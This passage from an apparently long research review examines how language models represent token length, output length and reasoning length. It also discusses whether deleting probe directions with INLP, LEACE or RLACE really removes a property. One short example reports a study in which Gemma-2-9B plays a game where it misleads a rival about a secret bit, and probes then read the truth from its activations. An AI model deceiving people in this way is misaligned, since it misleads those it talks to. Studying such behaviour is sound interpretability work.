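Token length may itself lie on a curve. In Claude's embeddings, lengths from 1 to 14 characters form a rough circle and also oscillate in a third dimension. These three dimensions capture 70 percent of the variance between the probes for different lengths. If Pythia-70M has a similar arrangement, ablating one direction would leave much of the information in place. Michaud's guess that length is stored in several directions would then be right, but those directions would be dimensions of one feature. Nanda's clean regression is compatible with this arrangement, just as the R² of 0.985 is compatible with a curved character count.

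Pythia-70M may also have less need for token lengths than it seems. Claude's heads start from the number of tokens and use token lengths only as a correction. Suppose token lengths vary independently, with a mean of 4.5 characters and a standard deviation of 2.5. A line of 12 tokens then averages 54 characters, and an estimate based only on the number of tokens is typically wrong by 2.5 × √12, or about 9 characters, which is one or two words. Michaud described a model that begins to predict a newline over the last couple of tokens in most lines. The model could do roughly that well without any information about token length.

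Finally, the edit may cancel itself out. To infer the width from earlier lines, the model has to measure those lines as well, and Claude seems to do so with a similar counting method. If Michaud added the length direction to every token, the earlier lines would seem longer by about as much as the current one, so the comparison between them would hardly change. The edit wouldn't cancel out in a model that has learned a fixed limit, such as the 80 characters common in Python code, because the limit would stay the same while the current line seemed longer. This could explain why the edit affected the second model so strongly, although it's unclear from the reply whether that model relied on a fixed limit.

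All three explanations assume that Pythia-70M works somewhat like Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test Pythia or ablate a single token-length direction. Two experiments on Pythia would help settle the question. One is to ablate the whole token-length subspace in the embeddings and check with new probes that no length information remains. The other is to shift the apparent token lengths in the current line only. If the newline then moves, the model does use token length, and the original edit failed because it affected every line equally.

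### The length of the model's own output

Other researchers have looked for the length, in tokens, of the text that a model writes. This length differs from all four quantities in the line-breaking task. It is also less well defined, because "output length" can mean the number of tokens written so far, the number still to come or the total.

In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen 2.5 models summarise sentences, and trained a small nonlinear network to predict from the activations how many tokens the model had generated so far. Predictions were best from the second layer's attention output, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.99 for almost every combination of model and prompt. The count of tokens generated so far is closer to a position than to a length, since it doesn't determine when the output will end.

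They then tried to predict length from each of the 5,120 coordinates of this attention output in Llama 2 13B separately. The best coordinate reached an R² of only 0.11 with an ordinary prompt and 0.38 with a prompt that stated the desired length. These results fit both a distributed code and a single direction that runs diagonally across many coordinates.

Multiplying the most predictive coordinates by a constant changed the length of the summaries. In one example, multiplying the top ten by −10 expanded a seven-word summary to 19 words, and multiplying them by 10 cut it to six. The same edit to the ten least predictive coordinates changed nothing. The method failed on models whose attention heads share some of their weights, unless Moon and colleagues fine-tuned those models first. They didn't remove the top coordinates and retrain the network, so the experiment can't show whether the other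 coordinates carry the same information.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain, and compared the probes with two simpler predictors. One always guesses the median number of remaining tokens. The other estimates the total length once, from the last token of the prompt, and then counts down by one at each step. The table shows the average error in tokens for Llama 3.1 8B.

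| Task | Constant guess | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up to a given number | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |

The probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and task, and it beat the countdown by more than one token in 13. The model's activations therefore often contain information about the remaining length that wasn't available at the end of the prompt. The probe's errors are still large, and some of the error comes from randomness in how the model chooses its words. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to the same GSM8K question, the answers' lengths typically differed from the median by 30 to 35 tokens.

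The main probe for remaining length reads the activations of all layers together, and in Qwen3 4B it was more accurate than a probe on any single layer. Different layers may hold different information about the remaining length, or the extra layers may just help the probe cancel noise.

Probes also transferred poorly between some tasks. A probe trained on counting had an error of 101 tokens on GSM8K, worse than the constant guess. Across all models, probes trained on natural-language tasks beat the constant guess on 29 of 44 other tasks, but probes trained on the counting tasks did so on only 2 of 28. When a model counts to 200, the number it has just written determines how much is left, so a probe can succeed by reading that number without finding any general direction for remaining length. The poor transfer is therefore better evidence that the probes read different quantities than that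 the model stores one quantity in two directions.

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the output by adding it to the residual stream at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B while the model answered GSM8K questions. Its answers averaged 227 tokens without steering, 155 with the strongest negative steering in their chosen range, and 283 with the strongest positive steering.

The results at other layers were messier. At layer 8, a moderate push that should have lengthened the answers shortened them from 232 to 202 tokens. At layer 16, the same push made 67 percent of answers reach the 1,024-token limit. Each layer's steering vector came from the all-layer probe. The probe's weights for one layer only have to work in combination with its weights for the other layers, so they need not form a good steering direction by themselves.

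Merzouk and colleagues didn't steer along random directions, so steering along an unrelated direction might have similar effects. They also didn't ablate the length direction or look for a second one. As they point out, their steering results don't show that the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

### The length of a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and shortening it saves computation. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) collected answers to 1,000 GSM8K questions from reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared answers with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to those with fewer than 100. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the reasoning-length direction.

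Adding a small multiple of these vectors at every layer made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter. Longer reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by about as much. In tests that steered one layer at a time, the middle layers had the largest effect.

The difference of means may capture more than length. Sun and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in each chain of thought, so the averages for long chains include many tokens hundreds of positions after the question. Long chains may also come from harder questions and contain more self-correction. The direction could combine length with token position, question difficulty and self-correction, and steering along any of these might change how long the model reasons.

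They then identified the 2 percent of attention heads that wrote most strongly along the direction for short reasoning, and removed that direction from the heads' output weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shortest 5 percent of reasoning chains on GSM8K grew from 73 to 93 tokens on average, and overall accuracy rose from 82 to 89 percent. But across five sets of maths problems, the average length of all its chains grew by only 3.6 percent. The other heads and all the MLPs could still write along the same direction, so the small overall change isn't evidence of a second direction. Sun and colleagues did not refit a probe or search for further directions.

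Other studies use "reasoning length" to mean other quantities. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that directions controlling the length are already present once the model has read the question. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so these directions must relate to a planned total. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes a linear regression that predicts a token's relative position in the reasoning. Relative position is a fraction, so a token halfway through a short chain has the same value as one halfway through a long chain.

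*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered the model towards or away from the region of activation space it reaches when it finishes reasoning. Up to a moderate strength, length changed smoothly and accuracy barely changed. At higher strengths, the model got stuck in loops and repeated steps without making progress. A longer output is therefore weak evidence of a length direction, since any edit that stops the model from finishing will also lengthen the output. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) compared different places to steer. Steering one group of layers controlled reasoning length reliably, while steering other groups of similar size was less effective. This helps locate the effect in the model, but it doesn't establish how many directions those layers use.

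### Several lengths or several directions?

Two probes for "length" can find different directions because they measure different quantities, but they can also find the same direction if one quantity determines the other in the training text. For example, if every line is 80 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is always 80 minus the number so far. A linear probe for one is then a probe for the other with its weights negated, and ablating its direction would seem to remove both.

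As with truth and negation, telling line width apart from character count requires texts in which they differ. Gurnee and colleagues used 28 different line widths, but they learned the need for such distinctions only after trying to understand line breaking with one-dimensional regression probes and making little progress. They didn't yet know that the model represents width and count separately, or that it stores the width only on newline tokens, and some of their probes targeted mixtures of quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

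## Does deleting the direction a probe found remove the property?

Michaud ablated a length direction in Pythia-70M and saw no change in where the model put its newlines. The refit test checks whether the ablation removed the length information by training a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe does as well as the first, the activations still contain the length information, so the unchanged newlines don't show that the model doesn't use length.

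The test grew out of work on removing gender from word vectors, where one deletion turned out to be too few.

### Deleting directions until no probe works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts from a set of vectors, each labelled with the value of the property, and works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
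2. Project out the probe's weights, so that this probe gives the same output for every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and project out its weights too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

For a property with two values, each round is a directional ablation with the probe's weights as v. For a property with more values, the probe has one weight vector per value, and each round removes the directions of all of them. Since nothing remains along the deleted directions, each new probe has to use weights perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

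Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the 15,000 words whose vectors leaned most strongly towards "he" or "she", plus 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier at first separated the two gendered groups perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3 percent, about chance. A small nonlinear network still reached 85 percent, so the method hides a property only from linear probes. The researchers concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

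### Running the model on what remains

A successful erasure doesn't show whether a model was using the property. To test this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran the rest of the model on the erased vectors and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Their model was BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides.

The study added two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions, because deleting hundreds of directions harms the model regardless of what they contain. The other gives the true labels back to the model and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

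The table shows their results for BERT's final layer when the model could see the word it had to predict. The model's accuracy before any deletion was 94 percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after INLP | Word accuracy after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
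| Broad part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy didn't predict how much the erasure mattered.

The first row is much harder to interpret. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties, and random deletions did more damage than INLP for two of them. For grammatical role, an alternative method needed to delete only 41 directions and lowered word accuracy by about 15 points,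 while deleting 41 random directions lowered it by 0.1. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical role, but INLP deleted too many directions to show it.

Elazar and colleagues also found that probes can recover an erased property from later layers. They erased the broad part of speech at one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers presumably rebuilt the property from nonlinear traces, which INLP leaves in place.

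### A refit test across five architectures

Many researchers still delete only the single direction that their probe found. Jiang tested what this achieves on three tasks in which a model has to keep track of something as it reads:

- Parity: is the number of 1s so far odd or even?
- Permutation composition: each token rearranges three objects in one of two ways. Which of the six possible orders are they in now?
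- Bracket depth: how many brackets are currently open, from 0 to 10?

Jiang trained a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that updates a fixed-size memory at each token) and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each had four layers and 128 coordinates per token. Jiang trained each architecture four times on every task, for a total of 60 runs.

After one deletion, a new probe was almost as accurate as the old one. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Both exceptions were Mamba runs on parity, and only one changed substantially. A new probe also recovered the property after all of the old probe's directions (ten for bracket depth) were deleted at once.

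Jiang then ran INLP for up to 100 directions and deleted the resulting subspace while the model worked on its task. The measure of damage was the relative drop:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity, where chance is 50 percent, a fall from 100 to 60 percent accuracy loses 40 of the 50 points above chance, a relative drop of 80 percent. Deleting one direction had caused relative drops of 0 to 4.9 percent on parity and permutations. Deleting the INLP subspace caused drops of 78 to 98 percent in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces of the same size caused drops of at most 3.9 percent. In an appendix, Jiang reports larger single-direction drops on parity, 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, but doesn't explain the difference. Even the transformer's 32 percent is far below its 94.5 percent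 drop when the INLP subspace was deleted.

These large drops are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. In eight of the ten combinations, Jiang erased the property at the last of the four layers, after which only a normalization step and the output layer remain. The erased property was also the answer the model had to give. If no linear probe can read the answer there, an ordinary linear output layer can recover little of it, so a successful erasure should ruin the task almost by construction.

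That makes one run of the tenth combination, Mamba on parity, very odd. INLP needed just 23 directions to bring a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4 percent, but deleting them caused no drop in the model's performance. The average drop across the four runs was only 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Jiang does not explain the odd run. Perhaps the normalization step turned a nonlinear trace into one that the output layer could read, or perhaps the new probe missed a remaining trace.

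Bracket depth is a better test of whether later layers use the property, since it was already readable in the first three layers. But INLP always reached its limit of 100 directions before probes fell to chance, and deleting 100 random directions out of 128 was destructive too. Jiang therefore also compared the damage after 32 deletions:

| Architecture | Drop after 32 INLP deletions | Drop after 32 random deletions |
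|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The first three models clearly depend on something in the deleted subspace. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM and GRU, which random deletions also harmed.

Jiang repeated the experiment on two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on parity and bracket depth. These models have 768 coordinates, and Jiang allowed up to 256 deletions. On parity, Pythia's relative drop was 0.71 and Mamba's was 0.89, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random deletions. Pythia's result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.35). On bracket depth, Pythia's drop of 0.92 is harder to interpret because random deletions also caused a drop of 0.42. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit, so Jiang treats the drops as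 lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure.

### What a drop in performance can tell us

Jiang mainly argues that neither a large drop nor a zero drop after deleting one direction shows whether the model needs the property. Either result would show this only if the deletion had removed the property, and the refit test shows that it didn't.

If deleting the direction doesn't lower performance, the model may not use the property, or it may read it from what remains. The deletion may also have changed almost nothing in the activations, as happened with Mamba-130M on parity. Jiang trained the probes on coordinates rescaled to have equal spread. Converting a probe's weights back to the original coordinates divides each weight by that coordinate's spread, so coordinates that barely vary can end up with the largest weights. In Mamba-130M, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction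 than along a random one. Deleting it lowered performance by 0.02 percent, although performance later turned out to depend mostly on the INLP subspace.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used the refit test to avoid misinterpreting a deletion that had no effect. In the experiments, Gemma-2-9B played a game in which it should tell an ally whether a secret bit was 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. Deleting a probe's direction left the model's answers unchanged, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly. Jayabahu reported this result as uninterpretable, as decided beforehand. Replacing the whole activation vector did flip the answers, so later layers were using something in it.

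A large drop in task accuracy can mislead too. On bracket depth, deleting one direction reduced models' accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe trained after the deletion read the depth as well as before. The depth was still present, so the models probably failed because their later layers had learned to read it along the deleted direction and, unlike the probe, weren't retrained after the edit.

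The same problem affects some of the INLP results. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still read parity in the LSTM with 86 percent accuracy, but the LSTM had lost 97 percent of its performance above chance. This shows that the LSTM relied on the deleted directions, but not how it would perform with no information about parity.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained separate "validation probes" on unedited activations and applied them to the edited ones without retraining. This is closer to the model's own situation, since its later layers aren't retrained after the edit either. A good edit should be complete, meaning the probes can no longer detect the target property, and selective, meaning it doesn't change what they detect about other properties. In tests on BERT, methods that delete a property scored much worse on the two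 criteria combined than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural. A validation probe may fail only because the edit disturbed the direction it uses, so this check can't replace the refit test.

A large effect from deleting a direction is still useful evidence if a good control doesn't produce one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the general truth direction found with Bürger and colleagues' method at one layer, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1 percent of statements. Removing random sparse autoencoder latents changed it on 0.7 percent. This supports the paper's claim that the direction has a causal effect, but it isn't enough to show that the model needs information about truth.

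Some studies use ablation to test whether a direction is necessary for an unwanted behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares ablating a fitted direction with ablating a random one. Ablating the random direction changed most of the model's responses but preserved the behaviour. Ablating the fitted direction removed most cases of the behaviour, though 9 survived in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other. Those cases might depend on a remaining trace of the same property or on something else, and counting them doesn't show which.

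Since random directions usually carry less variance than the probe's direction, Jiang also deleted random directions whose variance was within 20 percent of the probe's. Deleting these never caused a relative drop of more than 0.004, so the amount of variance deleted doesn't explain the damage.

The choice of layer also affects the result. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M, the bracket-depth probe was most accurate at the last of the 24 layers, where deleting its direction lowered performance by 0.7 percent. Four layers earlier, deleting a single direction lowered performance by 46 percent. A researcher who tested only the layer with the best probe would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered.

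### Does a surviving property mean that there are copies?

The refit test shows that a deletion failed, which is a much weaker finding than the model storing the property several times, as in the (y, y) example.

The most ordinary explanation is that the deletion used the wrong direction. A probe finds a read direction, which can be far from the write direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured a median cosine of 0.30 between the two directions in LLaMA 3.1 8B. At that cosine, deleting the read direction leaves √(1 − 0.30²), or about 95 percent, of the length of the average shift. A new probe can use what is left, even if the model wrote the property only once, along one direction.

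Ablating the difference of means would hide parity from every linear probe in one step. In Jiang's small models, INLP needed between 66 and 100 directions on average to erase parity, and in most of them it reached the limit before parity was erased. Jiang doesn't compare INLP with the single deletion, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) did so for gender in word vectors. It found that one projection based on the group means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The long series of successful probes is therefore at least partly due to how INLP chooses its directions.

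A classifier can also recover the property after the deletion from other features that correlate with it. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their projection on a single direction, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". They then deleted ten directions taken from pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", but a classifier could still recover the labels with 80.7 percent accuracy. Words that lean towards "he" evidently differ from words that lean towards "she" in many other ways that a classifier can use.

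A property can also survive deletion partly because the probe was trained on too few examples. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 coordinates at each token. When Jayabahu ran INLP with fewer examples than that, a new probe still had an AUROC of 0.727 after two deletions at one layer. With 4,000 examples, the AUROC was 0.600, close to the 0.58 that probes could reach on shuffled labels. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, many different weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the one that INLP deletes may have little to do with the property.

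A refit test can also make a deletion look more effective than it is. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, deleting three directions lowered a classifier's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 percent. But accuracy hardly changed when the researchers chose the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other. A refit test therefore needs separate data for finding the directions, training the new probe and scoring it.

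Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that, even with unlimited data, a single underlying variable can stay readable after a deletion if the coordinates mix it with other variables.

Evidence for real redundancy has to come from how the model responds to interventions. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) started from the idea that models store grammatical structure redundantly, so an ordinary probe may find one copy while the model uses another. Its probes were trained with dropout on their inputs, which sets random coordinates to zero so that a probe can't rely on just a few. Interventions based on these probes showed that question-answering models used grammatical structure, which interventions based on ordinary probes had missed. This is what we would expect if the ordinary probes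 had found only one of several copies, but a distributed code would give the same result, because dropout also forces a probe to combine many weak signals.

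## Can the number of directions be counted?

Deleting one well-chosen direction is enough to hide any two-valued property from linear classifiers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result in *LEACE*. Ravfogel and colleagues needed 35 rounds of INLP to hide gender from linear classifiers, and concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. The LEACE result helps explain what these larger numbers measure.

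### At most K − 1 directions

Suppose a property has K possible values, or classes. Each class has a label that is 1 for texts in the class and 0 for all others. The covariance between a coordinate and a label is zero if neither tends to rise or fall with the other. Belrose and colleagues proved that these three statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe predicts the class better than a constant guess.
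- The average activation is the same for every class.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every label.

When all classes have the same average activation, a linear probe can do no better than the best constant guess. The probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so its average output is the same for every class. Under the usual (convex) measures of error, giving that average every time does at least as well, on average, as giving the probe's varying outputs. If the classes' average activations differ, a probe can beat the best constant guess by tilting its weights slightly towards the difference.

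A linear edit hides the property from linear probes exactly when it removes every difference between the class averages. With K classes, these differences span at most K − 1 dimensions, so hiding gender with two values requires deleting one direction, and hiding a set of 18 part-of-speech tags requires deleting at most 17.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT. Their edit removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part-of-speech tags better than by always guessing the most common one. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while the smaller edit did little before layer 8 and lowered accuracy most at layer 11.

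The limit of K − 1 depends on how a researcher labels the property. If we treat the 150 character counts in Claude's line-breaking task as 150 classes, the limit is 149, although six dimensions capture nearly all the variance between the average activations for each count. If we treat the count as one number, a single deletion stops every linear regression from predicting it. After that deletion, a classifier could still tell many counts apart, because their averages lie on a curve. The limit also doesn't show how many copies of a property are stored, since one deletion erases y from the activation (y, y), which holds it twice.

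### One variable, two deletions

A small example shows how INLP can need more deletions than necessary. Let S and N be independent, bell-shaped variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The property is the sign of S, and N stands for something unrelated. The activation is

h = (S + N, N)

Only the first coordinate contains S, so the write direction is (1, 0). That coordinate also contains N, so reading it alone gives the right sign of S only 75 percent of the time. A trained probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which leaves exactly S, so it is always right. Its weights point along (1, −1), 45 degrees from the write direction.

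INLP deletes the probe's direction, (1, −1), and leaves

h′ = (S/2 + N, S/2 + N)

Both coordinates still contain some of S, with a correlation of 1/√5 (about 0.447), so a second probe with weights along (1, 1) gets the sign of S right about 65 percent of the time. Deleting that direction too leaves (0, 0). INLP therefore gives a count of two directions for one variable, and it also removes N.

Deleting the write direction (1, 0) instead leaves (0, N), which contains nothing about S. This method is called mean projection because it deletes the difference between the two classes' averages. Deleting a probe's direction, as INLP does, hides a two-valued property in one step only if the read and write directions are the same.

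LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, measures S along the read direction (1, −1) and subtracts the result along the write direction (1, 0), leaving (N, N). This also erases S, but the mean squared change to the activation is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection. Among all linear edits that hide a property from linear probes, LEACE changes the activations least.

Two edits can remove the same number of directions but do very different amounts of damage. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information before every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with a version of mean projection for many classes. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

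### Changing the coordinates changes the count

If the activation were (S, N), the read and write directions would both be (1, 0), and INLP would stop after one deletion. Adding the second coordinate to the first turns (S, N) into (S + N, N). This change, called a shear, loses no information, because subtracting the second coordinate reverses it. Every linear probe on one version has a counterpart on the other with identical outputs, but INLP counts one direction before the shear and two after it.

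Jin and colleagues proved this for the whole family (S + aN, N). With unlimited data, the count is one if a = 0 and two for every other value of a. The result also holds for probes with a penalty on large weights. Three other quantities equal one throughout:

- the number of underlying variables that determine the label
- the smallest number of projections that contain all the information about the label
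- the smallest number of dimensions that a linear edit must remove to make the activations independent of the label.

The theorem is about exact counts, and the practical effect can be small. At a = 0.1, the second probe would be right only 53 percent of the time, so a researcher who stops when accuracy is close to chance would probably count one direction. The remaining signal is strongest at a = 1, the case worked through above.

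With more coordinates, the count can be much further off. Jin and colleagues constructed activations with eight coordinates and a target that depends on two of them. A procedure that deletes one direction at a time stopped after two deletions. They then mixed the coordinates in 200 random ways, stretching some directions at least three times as much as others. After each mixing, the procedure needed eight deletions, which removed the entire space.

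Another test used activations from V-JEPA2, a video model, and probes that detect whether a hand is touching an object. The probes' AUROC was 0.82 before any deletions. After ten deletions, it was 0.67 in the original coordinates and averaged 0.78 in five remixed versions. The remixed versions scored higher in all 25 comparisons, although the images and labels were the same.

Rotations don't cause this problem, because they preserve lengths and angles. A researcher can also keep stretching and shearing from changing the count by measuring lengths and angles with the covariance of the activations, which changes along with the coordinates. In the eight-coordinate test, this version stopped after two deletions every time. Jin and colleagues caution that covariance is still a choice, and that nothing makes it the correct geometry for meaning.

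The geometry of the residual stream may affect what a transformer computes, because the normalization step at the start of each layer depends on the length of the residual stream vector, and a shear changes lengths. The coordinates therefore arguably can't be remixed arbitrarily, and Jin and colleagues accept that researchers can study the geometry if they state which one they use. But INLP's count still isn't the number of copies. If a model's own coordinates happened to be (S + N, N), INLP would count two directions for a single variable that the model writes along one.

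### Five numbers for one property

*The Confidence Manifold*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), provides a real example of the gap between methods. They gave language models each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with a correct and an incorrect answer. They then used probes on the activation at the last token to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

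They compared INLP with RLACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2022. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear predictor, trained to recover the property, and a projection of limited rank, chosen to prevent that. RLACE therefore looks for the deletion after which the best possible probe performs as badly as possible. The table shows the AUROC of probes before and after each method is applied.

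| Model | Before | After RLACE (one direction) | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

A single deletion achieved what 32 rounds of INLP did not. Besides the difference between read and write directions, overfitting probably contributed to INLP's poor results, as it did in Jayabahu's experiment. The GPT-2 probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data but only 0.77 on new questions. INLP did worst on the three larger models, where the probes had at least 3,072 coordinates to fit but only 1,634 answers to learn from.

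RLACE's success doesn't show that correctness is one-dimensional. Cho and colleagues point out that one deletion can always hide a two-valued property from linear probes, so the result can't distinguish a mechanism with one dimension from one with eight. They also estimated the number of dimensions in other ways, with very different results:

| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the activations spread over locally, whatever the label | 8–12 |
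| Partial least squares | How many directions, chosen for their covariance with the label, give the best probe | 2–8 |
| Distributed alignment search | How many dimensions to swap between two answers to flip a classifier's verdict most reliably | 1–5 |
| RLACE | How many directions to delete to defeat a linear probe | 1 |
| INLP | How many probe directions to delete, one after another, to reach chance | more than 32 |

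The method in the second row, partial least squares, has the same weakness as INLP. For a two-valued property, its first direction is the difference of means. In the example (S + N, N), that direction gives 75 percent accuracy, and adding a second raises it to 100 percent. The method would report two dimensions for one variable, because a probe needs the second direction to cancel N. The range of 2 to 8 may therefore include directions that help to remove noise but carry no information about correctness.

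Cho and colleagues consider distributed alignment search the only one of their interventions that limits the number of dimensions. It learns a subspace where swapping two examples' projections should swap their predicted labels. But the predictions came from a classifier trained on saved activations, so the test doesn't show how many dimensions the language model itself uses. The test also hardly distinguishes one dimension from five. In all five models tested, the score with one dimension was within 0.011 of the best.

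### Finding the subspace instead of counting

Since the number of directions depends on the method, a researcher might instead try to identify the subspace that holds a property and check what it contains. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) proposes two tests. One trains a probe on the part of the activation inside the subspace, and the other trains a probe on the part outside it. If the subspace contains the property, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail.

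They applied these tests to gender in BERT's representations of short biographies. They used separate data to estimate the subspace, train the probes and score them. A probe on the whole activation was right 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 53.5 percent for always guessing the more common gender.

| How they estimated the subspace | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a logistic probe | 99.3% | 98.7% |
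| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Principal components of the class averages | 99.2% | 58.2% |
| Covariance with the labels | 99.1% | 58.6% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% |
| Random directions | 60.3% | 99.1% |

Gender can be read about equally well from inside all five estimated subspaces, so this measure doesn't distinguish the methods. The two methods that search for the best direction for reading gender leave almost all the gender information outside the subspace, while the three based on class averages or covariance leave little.

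Naowarat and colleagues infer that BERT may store gender redundantly because a probe can read gender both inside and outside the logistic probe's subspace. A single write direction can produce the same pattern if it runs across many coordinates and a few of them are much less noisy than the rest. The first probe then relies mostly on those few, and a new probe can use the others. The low accuracy outside the LEACE subspace also doesn't rule out copies that always vary together.

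### What survives on new data

The theorem behind LEACE guarantees erasure only on data where the edit has made the class averages equal. A probe trained on the same sample used to fit the edit will therefore fail, even if the edit works badly on other texts. In the BERT test above, which used new data, the probe's accuracy after LEACE was about five points higher than it would have been from always guessing the more common gender.

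Jin and colleagues measured how large such errors can be when the property is known to have only one direction. They generated vectors with 1,024 independent coordinates and labeled each vector by the sign of its first coordinate. When they estimated the difference of means from 100 examples and deleted that direction, new probes still had an AUROC of 0.88. With 8,000 examples, the AUROC fell to 0.57. Sampling noise explains this. With 50 examples per class, the true difference in the first coordinate is about 1.6, but the random differences in the other coordinates have a combined length of about 6.4, so the estimated direction is about 76 degrees from the true one. A refit test on this data would wrongly suggest that the property has further directions.

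An estimated subspace can also miss directions when new data contains new classes. Naowarat and colleagues tried to erase speaker identity from HuBERT, a speech model with 768 coordinates. When they estimated the subspace from the same 40 speakers they tested on, speaker-identification accuracy fell to chance after LEACE. When they estimated it from 40 other speakers, a probe on the rest of the activation still identified the speaker 54 percent of the time, compared with under 3 percent by chance.

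More speakers helped, but only with a much larger subspace. The next table shows what remained after estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers.

| Dimensions deleted | Accuracy at identifying new speakers | Error rate at recognising speech sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

So hiding the identities of 40 known speakers takes at most 39 deleted directions, while hiding speakers in general took deleting nearly the whole space. The larger number plausibly reflects the many ways voices can differ, only some of which appear in a sample of 40. But the table doesn't show exactly how many dimensions speaker identity has, because accuracy declines gradually and the researcher has to decide where to stop.

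### What nonlinear readers can recover

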